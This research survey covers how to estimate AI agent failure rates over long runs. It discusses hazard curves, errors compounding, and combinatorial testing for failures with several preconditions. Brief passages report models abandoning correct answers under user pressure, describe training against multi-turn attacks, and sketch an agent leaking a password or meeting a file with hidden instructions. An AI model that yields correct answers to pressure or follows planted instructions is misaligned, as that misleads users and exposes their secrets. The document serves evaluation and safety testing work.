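More fundamentally, none of these data show when a run failed. METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail, so the curves show only that agents complete a smaller share of two-hour tasks than of one-hour tasks. Inferring the risk of failure at each step from these curves requires assuming that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task with another hour of the same work added.

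That assumption looks doubtful. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Success rates therefore hardly drop over that range. A survival curve would show this as a low hazard, even though it reflects the difficulty of the tasks and not what happens inside a run. Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that a model by Moss that allows for this changes the 80% horizons by about a factor of ten.

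Differences in difficulty between tasks can make the hazard appear to fall when it is constant for each task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose, for example, that an agent attempts 500 easy tasks, with a constant 1% chance of failing at each step, and 500 hard ones, with a constant 10% chance.

| Steps completed | Easy runs surviving | Hard runs surviving | Overall hazard at the next step |
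|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 5.5% |
| 10 | 452 | 174 | 3.5% |
| 20 | 409 | 61 | 2.2% |
| 50 | 303 | 3 | 1.1% |

The overall hazard falls by four-fifths because the hard runs fail sooner, leaving a larger share of easy ones. The risk at each step does not fall within any single run. A tester who saw only the last column might wrongly conclude that the agent becomes more reliable after the early steps.

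A different agent could have produced the same column with 1,000 equally difficult tasks and a hazard that really does fall from 5.5% to 1.1%. One run per task can't distinguish the two agents, however many tasks there are. Two runs per task can. In both cases, 47% of runs survive 20 steps. If the tasks are all alike, two runs of the same task both survive with probability $0.47^2$, or 22%. If half are easy and half are hard, the probability is

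$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.99^{20})^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.90^{20})^2 \approx 34\%,$$

because two runs of an easy task usually both survive and two runs of a hard one usually don't.

METR's data look much more like the mixture. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's calculation that a model's repeated runs of a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent.

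Zhao turned this idea into a test of the hazard within tasks. If the hazard is constant, two 20-step runs carry the same total risk as one 40-step run, so the 34% in the example is also the chance that a single run survives 40 steps. If the hazard rises during a task, a single run's chance of survival drops to 34% sooner, at about 28 steps for a within-task $\kappa$ of 2. If the hazard falls, the drop takes longer, about 63 steps for a $\kappa$ of 0.6. Comparing the curve for single successes with the curve for double successes therefore shows how the hazard changes during a task, provided that the spread of difficulty is the same at every length.

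The results undermine the claim that hazards fall. Zhao first simulated a constant hazard on tasks of varying difficulty, and the usual Weibull fit gave a $\kappa$ of 0.53, lower than the values Hamilton found for leading models. A fitted $\kappa$ below 1 can therefore occur whether the hazard within each task falls, stays constant or rises. Zhao then analysed METR's two public releases, which contain about 42,000 and 24,000 runs, and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five most capable models in the older release, Zhao found evidence of a rising hazard, with within-task $\kappa$ estimates between 2.3 and 4.1.

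This evidence for a rising hazard is weaker than it sounds. Runs that start together may share a cause of failure, such as a server problem, so their results match more often than those of independent runs, which can look like a rising hazard. Zhao addressed this by comparing runs from different batches, and the result for the older release held up. In the newer release, nine of the ten leading models showed the same pattern when Zhao counted all pairs of runs, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. The analysis also assumes that a long task is just a longer version of a short one. If tasks that take people twice as long are more than twice as hard for AI, the estimate will exceed 1 even if the hazard within each run is constant.

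Testing the same kind of task at several lengths is a more direct approach. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave models repetitive jobs, such as replacing letters in a string according to a rule, and varied the number of items. Accuracy fell faster than exponentially and collapsed around a characteristic length, a drop the paper calls an accuracy cliff. A test that used only shorter tasks would have made the models look reliable.

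Results on more varied work are mixed. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the model Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. If the hazard were constant, it would complete 33% of tasks four times as long, but it completed only 22.2%. The paper presents this as part of a general pattern of faster-than-geometric decline, yet the average decline across all ten models was slower than geometric. The models completed 76.3% of short tasks, so a constant hazard predicts roughly 34% on the long ones. They completed 50.5% of those, and 52.1% of very long tasks.

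### Timing failures inside conversations

Conversations are easier to study because a tester can grade every turn and record exactly when the first failure occurs. Many conversations end without a failure, and survival analysis counts each of these only for as long as it lasted. The standard *Kaplan–Meier* method finds the fraction of runs still going at each step that fail there, then multiplies the survival rates together as in the formula for $S(t)$.

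*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) studied how long nine models stick to a correct answer under pressure. Each conversation began with an exam question that the model had answered correctly, followed by up to eight challenges, such as an appeal to expert opinion or a rude expression of doubt. A model counted as failing at the first turn where it abandoned its answer. The data covered 36,951 turns.

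The risk depended strongly on what the user had just said. The researchers converted each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how far the meaning moved from one message to the next. Abrupt shifts were associated with a much higher hazard, about 4.7 times as high for GPT-4o. More total movement since the start of the conversation was associated with a lower hazard. In one set of models, conversations with more total movement lasted 1.4 to 2.6 times as long before failing.

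The finding about abrupt shifts is plausible, but the protective effect of gradual drift is questionable. The models behind the 1.4 to 2.6 figures summarized drift over the whole conversation, and a conversation that survives longer has more turns to accumulate drift. Long survival could therefore cause high drift instead of the reverse. In a second type of model, which compares conversations turn by turn, accumulated drift was also associated with lower risk. But this is hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper, which defines its high-risk group as the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated drift. Those conversations typically failed after about four turns, compared with nearly eight for the low-risk group.

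The history of a conversation helps to predict its failure, which may be the more useful result for testing. An alarm based on one of the models warned of 76% of failures before they happened, typically two turns ahead, but also went off in 19% of the conversations that never failed. The trial included only 140 conversations.

How the hazard changes from step to step can also differ between models. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapts the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment in which children can eat one marshmallow now or wait and receive two. At each of 20 steps, the model chose to wait or eat, and eating counted as a failure. Across 84,540 runs of eight models, 6.2% failed at the first step and 17.6% failed in total. The hazard averaged about 0.7% over the remaining 19 steps, so failure was roughly nine times as likely at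 the first step as at an average later one.

That average combines three patterns. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had nearly flat hazards. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mostly at the start. For Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, the hazard peaked twice, once early and once late.

The mixture problem applies here too, because the researchers varied the instructions. Telling a model to act as a child multiplied the odds of failure at each step by 8.65 compared with telling it to act as an adult. Some of the early spike may therefore come from high-risk personas failing first. But a mixture of personas with constant hazards can't produce a second peak, because its overall hazard can only fall. The late peaks are better evidence that the risk really changes during a run, although the models are small or old by current standards and eating an imaginary marshmallow is a very different failure from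 deleting a database.

Models can also start failing late in long conversations. *One Battle After Another* (2025) tested models in dialogues of up to 50 turns as instructions and topics accumulated. The steepest drops shared across models came at turns 4–5 and 11–12, and the best models had failed in half of their dialogues by around turn 15. The first drop comes just after the simulated user typically runs out of patience, so the benchmark's rules may partly explain it. MiniMax-M2 would have ranked with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro in a ten-turn test, but its performance fell sharply after turn 10 and was no better than the second tier's by turn 15.

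Training can move failures later too. In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to resist attacks spread over several turns. In tests of up to ten turns, the training made unsafe answers less common and shifted the remaining ones to later turns. A developer who tested only the first few turns before and after training would have overestimated the improvement.

### When short tests are enough

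How far a tester can extrapolate from short runs depends on how the hazard changes over a run. Suppose 3,000 runs of 10 steps have no failures, which bounds the risk over the first 10 steps at 0.1%. Under a Weibull curve, a run ten times as long has $10^\kappa$ times the total hazard. The bound for a 100-step run is then about 1% if the hazard is constant, 0.4% if it falls with $\kappa = 0.6$, and 9.5% if it rises with $\kappa = 2$.

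Short tests work well when the hazard is constant. They also work when it spikes early or falls steadily, because assuming a constant rate then overstates the long-run risk, which is the safer error. If the hazard falls because the tasks are a mixture of easy and hard ones, the tester should use the resources saved by short runs to test more tasks. Long runs would mostly show how the agent behaves on easy tasks, because it would already have failed the hard ones.

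A rising hazard makes short tests misleading, and a hazard with two peaks can make them more so. A tester who stops between the peaks sees some failures followed by a period with few, and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the danger has passed.

The shape of the risk over a run also depends on whether the tester times the original mistake or the visible failure. Wang and colleagues had an AI model trace the causes of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original mistake typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the visible failure came a further 67% of the run's length later. A test that stopped halfway would usually have included the mistake but not the failure. The measured risk would have been concentrated early in the run if the tester timed the mistakes, and late if the tester timed the visible failures.

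Testers can measure the shape $\kappa$ by running some tests at full length, but rare failures require many such runs. When few runs fail, measuring $\kappa$ to a given relative error takes about as many failures as measuring the failure probability does. Ten failures leave an error of about 32%, so an estimate of 1 would be compatible with anything from a clearly falling hazard to a clearly rising one. Reducing the error to 10% again takes 100,000 runs for a one-in-1,000 failure, and this time all of them must be full-length. A tester who can't do that many has to assume a shape, perhaps one measured for a more common failure, or include enough full-length runs to bound the risk without assuming a shape.

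## How do earlier errors change the chance of later ones?

An agent's hazard can rise during a run either because the run has become long or because the agent is building on earlier mistakes. These explanations are hard to separate in ordinary runs, since longer runs also contain more mistakes. Separating them requires an experiment that varies the mistakes and keeps the length fixed.

### Putting errors into the history

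Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn it gets one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the result. Of seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, all but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

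The researchers also scored each turn against the model's own previous total, so that a wrong total at turn 5 would not automatically make turn 6 wrong. Accuracy still fell as the run went on. To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones in the same format, made a chosen fraction of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Any drop since turn 1 when the invented history contains no errors must be due to the length of the run, and any further drop as the fraction of errors rises must be due to the errors.

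After an error-free history, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, and their accuracy fell further as the researchers added errors to the history. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect *self-conditioning*. The effect of length was smaller in larger models, but the effect of errors was not. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history but got steadily worse as the share of errors grew. Self-conditioning may occur because language models learn to continue the pattern of a text, and the most natural continuation of a long list of wrong sums is another wrong sum.

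The Qwen3 models resisted this effect in thinking mode, where they write out their reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to get answers right instead of continuing a pattern, or because the software deletes their old reasoning after each turn. Prompting Gemma3 to think step by step did not remove the effect. Telling models to recheck their total at every turn did not remove it either, because rechecking used up Gemma3's context and gave the Qwen3 thinking models more chances to make mistakes. Deleting all but the latest turns helped a lot, but only because the latest total is all the model needs for this task. An agent fixing a bug usually needs to remember more.

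Most leading models now reason before they act, so self-conditioning in this pure form is probably less of a problem than it was in 2025. But an agent can also carry an error forward by reasoning carefully from a false belief, such as that a file doesn't exist. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld. These are rough judgments about runs that had already failed, and they are much weaker evidence than the experiment.

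Also, self-conditioning can worsen a run only after its first error. The chance of a run with no errors depends only on how accurate the model is after an error-free history, so self-conditioning played no part in Qwen3-32B's collapse by turn 15.

### Errors in agents' runs

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in 2,518 runs by agents built on Claude, GPT, Gemini and several open models. They had a label for every step of the software and computer-use runs, which averaged about 30 steps. A step counted as wrong if the agent committed to a decision that was mistaken given the evidence it had at the time and that led away from a solution.

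In software tasks, agents got 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4% wrong after an incorrect one. In computer-use tasks, which the agents carried out in a command line, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. An AI judge sorted the mistakes into new ones and consequences of earlier ones. The share of mistakes that were new fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third.

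Whether an agent recovered from a mistake depended heavily on the environment. Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed their first mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues treat these recovery figures as provisional because the samples were smaller. About 43% of the failed runs went wrong gradually, with no single turning point.

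Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs, and their findings suggest why errors last so long. The original mistake usually came early, and in 74 runs the agents kept and reused the resulting false belief. In 68 runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the visible failure, but agents acted on this evidence in only seven. Teams sometimes responded to signs of trouble, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but not the belief that had caused the problem.

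This sample contains only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents recover from an early fault. The procedure also tends to place the origin of a failure early, because the AI annotator looked for the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. Human annotators had labelled the decisive mistake in some of the runs. The AI's choice was within one step of theirs in 59% of those runs, and when the two differed, the AI's was usually earlier.

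### How much of this is task difficulty?

Wang and colleagues cite a finding that edits by SWE-agent, an early coding agent, eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time with GPT-4, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Such figures are hard to interpret because the failed edit may have confused the model, or the file may just have been hard to edit.

In Rahman and colleagues' software figures, the agent gets 40.4% of steps wrong after an error and 3.0% after a correct step. Differences in difficulty between runs could produce these figures even if errors had no effect on later steps. Suppose that 12% of runs are so hard that the agent gets 40.4% of the steps wrong, each independently of the others, and that the remaining 88% contain no errors. Every wrong step then comes from a hard run, so the next step is wrong 40.4% of the time. Most correct steps come from easy runs, so the step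 after a correct one is wrong only 3.0% of the time.

That extreme version can't be right, because at least 306 of the several hundred software runs contain a mistake, which is far more than 12%. A milder mixture could still explain part of the jump. The labeling could also explain part of it, since an agent that spends four steps carrying out one bad decision may have all four labeled as wrong.

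Comparing repeated runs of the same task removes the differences between tasks. Lee's *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), as Wang and colleagues report it, did this for a set of tool-use tasks. With the model and task held fixed, a departure from the usual sequence of tool calls was associated with an increase of 22.7 percentage points in the chance that the next call would also depart from it. This supports a real effect within runs, although an unusual call isn't necessarily a mistake. Other evidence points towards task difficulty as the explanation. Wang and colleagues also cite work by EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues on predicting which runs will fail, in which almost all the apparent success came from comparing runs of different tasks. Early in a run, predictions of which attempts at a single task would fail were little better than guesses.

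The experiment by Sinha and colleagues is therefore the best evidence that earlier errors cause later ones, but it used a simple task and models that didn't reason. The runs that Rahman and colleagues studied are much more realistic, but the jump from 3.0% to 40.4% is best read as an upper estimate of the causal effect.

### Why long chains can succeed more often than expected

In APIFlow-Bench, Wan and colleagues found that models completed long chains of subtasks more often than independent errors would predict, although one might expect the opposite if earlier errors make later ones more likely. This held for GPT-5.5 and for all 19 models together. They predicted each model's success on a chain by multiplying its success rates on the separate subtasks, which came from the same simulated world. For chains of two, the predicted and actual success rates were both about 84%. For chains of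 20, the predicted rate was 41.4% and the actual rate was 74.4%. These figures exclude two worlds in which no model passed some of the chains.

Wan and colleagues warn that the grading explains part of the gap. A chain's grade depends on its last subtask and on earlier work that later subtasks need, so an agent can make a mistake in the middle and still pass. A typical successful run made fewer calls than there were subtasks, so some subtasks had no call of their own. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of separate subtasks. At that rate, it would pass six independent subtasks in a row about 73% of the time, which is close to its 72.7% success on chains of 20. If the grader in effect checks only about six things, independent errors could explain the result.

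Their other explanation is that a model that handles the early part of a world tends to handle the rest. Two of the nine worlds accounted for about three-quarters of the failures. The models passed 4% and 18% of the 20-subtask runs in those two worlds and about 92% in the other seven. In those two worlds, they nearly always got the system into the correct state but then gave a wrong or incomplete final answer. A longer chain seems to fail mainly because it is more likely to include an obstacle that stops almost every attempt, and much less because small risks add up.

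### A two-state model

A simple model shows how clustered errors and unexpectedly frequent success fit together. Suppose the chance of an error depends only on whether the last step was correct or wrong. It is $a = 0.030$ after a correct step and $c = 0.404$ after a wrong one, as in the software runs. In the long run, the share of wrong steps $\bar p$ must satisfy

$$\bar p = (1-\bar p)\,a + \bar p\,c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \bar p = \frac{a}{1-c+a} \approx 4.8\%.$$

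A run of 100 steps has no errors if the first step is correct and each later step is correct given that the previous one was, which has a probability of $(1-\bar p)(1-a)^{99}$, or about 4.7%. If errors were independent with the same average rate, the probability would be $(1-\bar p)^{100}$, or about 0.7%. Both models give an average of 4.8 errors per run, but errors cluster in the two-state model, so more runs have none.

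Clustering also produces more runs that go badly wrong. The table compares independent errors, the two-state model, and the mixture of hard and easy runs described above. All three have the same average error rate.

| How errors arise | 100 steps without an error | At least three errors in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, at 4.8% per step | 0.7% | 1% |
| Two-state model | 4.7% | 37% |
| 12% of runs are hard, the rest have no errors | 88% | 12% |

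The last two rows have the same step-to-step error rates, 3.0% and 40.4%, yet almost every run would contain an error under one and most runs would contain none under the other. These rates alone therefore can't determine how often complete runs succeed. The tester also needs to know how much runs differ from each other.

When errors make later errors more likely, clean runs become more common if the average error rate stays fixed, as in the table. If the 3.0% risk of an error after a correct step stays fixed instead, the number of clean runs hardly changes, because $c$ matters only after an error. Until the first error, the two-state model has a constant hazard of 3.0% per step.

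The model does not fully describe real agents because the effect of a mistake fades too quickly. The chance of an error falls from 40% one step after a mistake to 18% after two steps, 10% after three, and nearly its average level after five. In Wang and colleagues' runs, by contrast, false beliefs typically lasted for most of the run.

### A bound that points the wrong way

*Beyond pass@1* makes the opposite claim about correlated errors. It supposes that each of $T$ steps fails with probability $\varepsilon$ and that the failures of any two steps have a positive covariance $\rho\varepsilon^2$. It then states that

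$$P(\text{all steps succeed}) \le \exp\!\left(-\varepsilon T - \frac{\rho\varepsilon^2\,T(T-1)}{2}\right),$$

which would make complete success less likely than under independence.

A simple case refutes the stated bound. Suppose that all the steps fail together with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise all succeed. The errors are then perfectly correlated, and the chance of complete success is $1-\varepsilon$ however long the run is. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, it is 99%, compared with 37% for independent errors. The covariance is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, or 0.0099, so the bound is about $e^{-50}$, or $2 \times 10^{-22}$.

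Positive correlation between errors increases the variance of the number of failed steps. If the average stays the same, this wider spread usually means more runs with many errors and also more runs with none. Correlation between pairs of steps doesn't fully determine the chance of a run with no errors, which also depends on how three or more errors combine. But when one error simply raises the chance of the next, as in the two-state model, a run with no errors is always more likely than it would be if errors were independent and had the same average rate.

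In the paper's measurements, models did not do consistently better or worse than they would if errors were independent. On medium tasks, which the paper treats as twice as long as short ones, six of the ten models did worse. On long tasks, treated as four times as long, only GLM-4.5 Air and Qwen3 30B did worse, and the other eight did better. Several of these differences are within the margin of error.

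The multipliers are also doubtful. Short tasks take a person up to 5 minutes and long ones 30 to 120, a ratio of at least six. And human time is a poor guide to the number of steps, because document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks that take as long need 15 to 25. The paper's evidence for correlated errors is that GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first subtask in 1% of short runs and 25% of very long ones. A simpler explanation is that the longest tasks are harder from the start.

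In the data, success falls as tasks get longer, and the size of the drop depends on the kind of work. The average score, with credit for partly finished tasks, dropped from 0.90 on short software tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document tasks.

### Which kinds of dependence make testing harder?

Dependence between errors can make a tester's estimate wrong if the tester tries to save money by measuring individual steps and calculating the risk of a run from them. Counting failures over complete runs avoids this problem.

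If a single error counts as a failure, clustering makes failures harder to find. Suppose that one step in 100,000 is wrong. With independent errors, about one 100-step run in 1,000 contains an error. If the same number of errors come in bursts that last ten steps on average, only about one run in 9,000 does, so finding one takes about nine times as many runs. A tester who knew only the error rate per step would plan far too few runs.

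Clustering does, however, make failures that need several errors close together more common. In the two-state model, three errors in a row occur in 37% of runs instead of 1%, so a few runs are enough to see them. A tester who measured single steps and multiplied the error rates would expect them to be rare, which is the more dangerous mistake because it makes an unsafe agent look safe. Tests that start each step from a clean history make this underestimate worse, since they sample only the steps with a 3.0% risk. Adding histories that already contain mistakes, as Sinha and colleagues did, would show how the agent behaves after an error.

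When the dependence comes from differences between tasks, the money is again better spent on new tasks than on repeated runs.

When an agent can correct its errors, failures become rarer, but the risk depends more on the test conditions. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which an agent has a 3% chance of making an error at each step and, while the error remains, a 5% chance per step of failing irreversibly. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps without recovery, compared with about 60% if the agent has a 25% chance per step of correcting the error. A test environment with more helpful error messages than the real one could therefore make an agent look much safer than it is.

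The link between errors can also save testers effort, because they are much more likely to find further errors in a run that has just gone wrong than in one that hasn't. But they first have to notice the error. In 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the last step looked correct. When they asked six leading AI models to find the first mistake in flawed runs, the best result was 27% for software and 32% for computer use. A small model that they trained on labelled runs did better, so models can learn to find these mistakes, but this training requires someone to label the runs first.

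## How does the number of preconditions for a failure set the cost of finding it?

Some failures occur only when several things happen in the same run. Suppose an agent leaks a password only if three ordinary events happen in this order: it reads a configuration file, one of its uploads fails, and it is asked to paste its log into a public ticket. The *failure depth* is the number of separate conditions or ordered events that must occur before a failure appears. The leak has a depth of three, whether the events span 5 steps or 500.

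If each of the leak's three preconditions has a one-in-ten chance of occurring when it is needed, the leak occurs in one run in 1,000, and each further precondition would make it ten times rarer. The number of runs that random testing needs to find a failure therefore grows exponentially with the number of preconditions. A tester can sometimes avoid this growth by finding the preconditions one at a time.

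### The combination lock

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error, study this problem with an imaginary combination lock. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes a version in which the correct action at each step leads to the next step and a wrong one ends the run. A learner that doesn't adapt its exploration has to guess every action correctly in a single run.

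A lock that needs six correct choices in a row, with ten options for each, has $10^6$ combinations. If nothing happens until the lock opens, a tester may have to try them all. If the lock clicks after every correct choice, and the tester can return to the last correct state after a wrong one, each choice takes at most ten tries and the whole lock takes at most 60. For $d$ choices with $m$ options each, the clicks reduce the maximum number of tries from $m^d$ to $md$.

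The table covers testers who have only one of these advantages. Its figures are numbers of individual choices, so a full attempt at the lock counts as six. One column is for a tester who sets the lock, and the other is for a tester who watches an agent choose at random, which is closer to most agent testing.

| Progress | Restart from saved states | Tester chooses (at most) | Agent chooses at random (on average) |
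|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | No | 6 million | 6 million |
| Hidden | Yes | 1.1 million | over 1 million |
| Visible | No | 210 | 1.1 million |
| Visible | Yes | 60 | 60 |

Restarting from a saved state saves little work by itself because the tester doesn't know which state to use. There are ten saved states after one choice and 100,000 after five, and only one at each stage is correct. The tester can run early choices once for all the combinations that share them, but still has to try a million endings.

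Visible progress alone is enough when the tester sets the lock, because the tester can repeat the choices already known to be correct. When the agent chooses, the tester can't do this and still needs a million runs, although abandoning each run at the first wrong choice cuts the average run to 1.1 choices.

Li (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets*, proved a more general version of the result about restarting. Li's learner can start runs from random states at any stage, and good states are well represented among them. But every state looks new, so the learner can't tell good ones from bad, and the number of runs it needs to find a nearly optimal strategy can still grow exponentially with the number of steps. Li also puts a second lock later in the run, which hides the effect of the earlier choices unless the learner has already guessed the later ones. This prevents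 the learner from working backwards from the last choice. If the restart points satisfy a stricter condition, the exponent grows only with the square root of the number of steps.

Progress signals can also mislead a tester. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tests its method on a "diabolical combination lock", in which the intermediate rewards lead away from the solution. A tester who always restarted from the highest-scoring state in such a lock would keep returning to the wrong states.

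### Random schedules with a guarantee

The lock is a pessimistic model because every choice in it matters. In many real failures, only a few events matter, and everything else can happen in any order. *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, 2010) uses this fact to test programs that run several *threads*, or sequences of instructions, at once. The order in which threads take turns can vary between runs, and some bugs appear only in rare orders. A program with $n$ threads and $k$ steps in total has roughly $n^k$ possible orders.

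Burckhardt and colleagues define the depth of a concurrency bug as the smallest number of ordering constraints sufficient to trigger it. If one thread uses an object before another has created it, the depth is 1. If one thread checks that an object exists, a second deletes it, and the first then tries to use it, the depth is 2, because the deletion must come after the check and before the use.

Choosing the next thread at random at every step works badly even for simple bugs. Suppose that a bug appears only if one of two threads takes 22 steps before the other takes any. Coin flips produce this order about once in 4 million runs. The scheduler that Burckhardt and colleagues designed, *probabilistic concurrency testing*, produces it in half of all runs because it makes far fewer random decisions:

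1. Give each thread a random priority, and always run the highest-priority thread that isn't waiting for something.
2. Before the run, pick $d-1$ of the $k$ steps at random.
3. When the run reaches one of those steps, move the current thread below all the threads that still have their original priority.

For a bug of depth 1, it is enough that the thread that has to be late gets the lowest priority, which has a chance of $1/n$. Each further constraint needs one of the priority changes to fall at the right step, which has a chance of $1/k$. The scheduler therefore finds a bug of depth $d$ in a single run with probability at least

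$$\frac{1}{n\,k^{d-1}}.$$

With 5 threads, 100 steps and a depth of 3, this is $1/(5 \times 100^2)$, or 1 in 50,000. The program has about $8 \times 10^{69}$ possible orders. Doubling the number of steps squares the number of orders but only quadruples the expected number of runs, to 200,000. At 100 steps, an extra ordering constraint multiplies the expected number of runs by 100. The expected number of runs therefore grows polynomially with the length of the run and exponentially with the depth of the bug.

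The guarantee also makes clean runs more informative. In ordinary random testing, 150,000 clean runs show only that a failure is rarer than about one in 50,000. With the guarantee, each run has at least that chance of triggering any given bug of depth 3, so 150,000 runs have at most a 5% chance of missing it. The guarantee covers only the inputs the tester used.

Actual detection rates can be far higher than the guarantee. One test program, a component of Microsoft's distributed computing system Dryad, had a bug of depth 2. The guaranteed rate was 1 in 50,000, but the scheduler found the bug in 16% of runs. A million runs under heavy load with the ordinary scheduler never triggered it. Detection rates often exceed the guarantee because there are several ways to trigger a bug, or because the program repeats the faulty code many times.

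Burckhardt and colleagues also reduced $k$ by several orders of magnitude by counting only the operations through which threads affect each other. Partial-order reduction, a method from model checking, also relies on the fact that the order of independent operations doesn't matter. Someone testing an agent could similarly reduce $k$ by counting in a coarser unit. If only 10 of the 100 steps in the example could matter, the expected number of runs would fall from 50,000 to 500.

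### Covering every small combination

Testers who can set conditions directly don't have to rely on chance. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a device with 20 settings of 10 values each, which has $10^{20}$ possible configurations. Suppose every failure depends on at most four settings. There are 4,845 ways to choose four settings and 10,000 ways to set each group of four, which makes about 48 million combinations. But each test sets all 20 values, so it covers 4,845 of these combinations. Covering them all would take 10,000 tests if none overlapped, and takes about 20,000 in practice.

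Such a set of tests is called a *covering array*. For a fixed depth and number of values, the number of tests grows only logarithmically with the number of settings. Depth again matters most, since covering every combination of values for any six settings would take at least a million tests.

Kuhn and colleagues counted the conditions needed to trigger real software failures. In recalls of medical devices, testing every pair of settings would have caught 97% of the 109 failures that were described in enough detail to analyze, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six.

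These records probably understate the number of failures that need many conditions. A failure that needs ten will rarely occur, so few people will report it, and those who do may be unable to explain it. The records of another 233 medical device recalls lacked the detail needed to count conditions. The best way around this bias is to look at programs small enough to test completely. According to *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, several studies found that covering all combinations of four to six factors caught every fault that exhaustive testing did.

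Covering arrays ignore the order of events, but order matters in the password example. *Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing* (Kuhn, Higdon et al., 2012) introduced *sequence covering arrays*, which are sets of tests that put every group of $t$ events in every possible order, with other events allowed in between. Two tests are enough to cover all pairs, one with the events in any order and one with that order reversed. Larger groups need more tests, but still surprisingly few.

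| Events | Possible orders | Tests to cover all orders of 3 | Tests to cover all orders of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 720 | 10 | 38 |
| 10 | 3.6 million | 14 | 72 |
| 20 | $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ | 22 | 134 |
| 80 | $7 \times 10^{118}$ | 42 | 264 |

The number of tests needed to cover every order of any three events grows logarithmically with the number of events. *Sequence Covering Arrays* (Chee, Colbourn and colleagues, 2013) gives a short argument for the upper limit. A random order of all the events puts three particular events in a given order with probability 1/6, so $N$ random orders all fail to do so with probability $(5/6)^N$. Ten events have 720 ordered triples. The expected number that $N$ orders miss is $720 \times (5/6)^N$, which is below 1 when $N$ is 37, so some set of 37 orders must cover them all. With 100 events there are 970,200 ordered triples, but the same argument gives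 only 76 orders. Well-chosen orders can cover all the triples in fewer tests, 14 for 10 events and 44 for 100.

The method assumes that each event happens exactly once and that the tester can put the events in any order. The second assumption often fails in real systems. When Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues used the method on a laptop system with several attached devices, half of their 12 initial tests were impossible because they called for a scan before opening the application that performs it. After adjusting the tests, they found several errors that pairs of events couldn't explain.

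### Are the failures of AI agents shallow?

A tester first has to decide what counts as an event in a transcript. A practical definition is anything the tester can add, remove or move while keeping the run realistic, such as a user's request, a tool error, a file containing hidden instructions, or a summary that replaces older messages. This choice affects which combinations the tests are guaranteed to cover. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, could treat each altered image as one value of a factor or split the alteration into two factors, type and severity. Splitting allows fewer tests, but covering every pair of factor values then no longer guarantees covering every pairing of an altered image with an altered question.

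*Delta debugging*, an older method for shrinking software tests, could give an upper bound on the depth of a known failure. It repeatedly removes parts of a failing input, keeping each removal that leaves the failure in place, until every remaining part is necessary. *SkillReducer* (2026) uses it to shorten the descriptions that tell agents when to use a skill, and *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) uses it on the worked examples in prompts. Shrinking a whole transcript is harder because removing one message can change everything the agent does afterwards. If the failure appears in only 10% of runs, testing each removal also takes many runs to tell whether the failure is still there.

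Studies of failed runs provide indirect evidence about depth. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted a coding agent from many points in 47 failed runs and measured its chance of success from each. In 17 runs, a single step accounted for at least half of the total drop in that chance, and in the other 30 the chance fell more gradually. A weaker agent had 20 sudden drops and 40 gradual ones.

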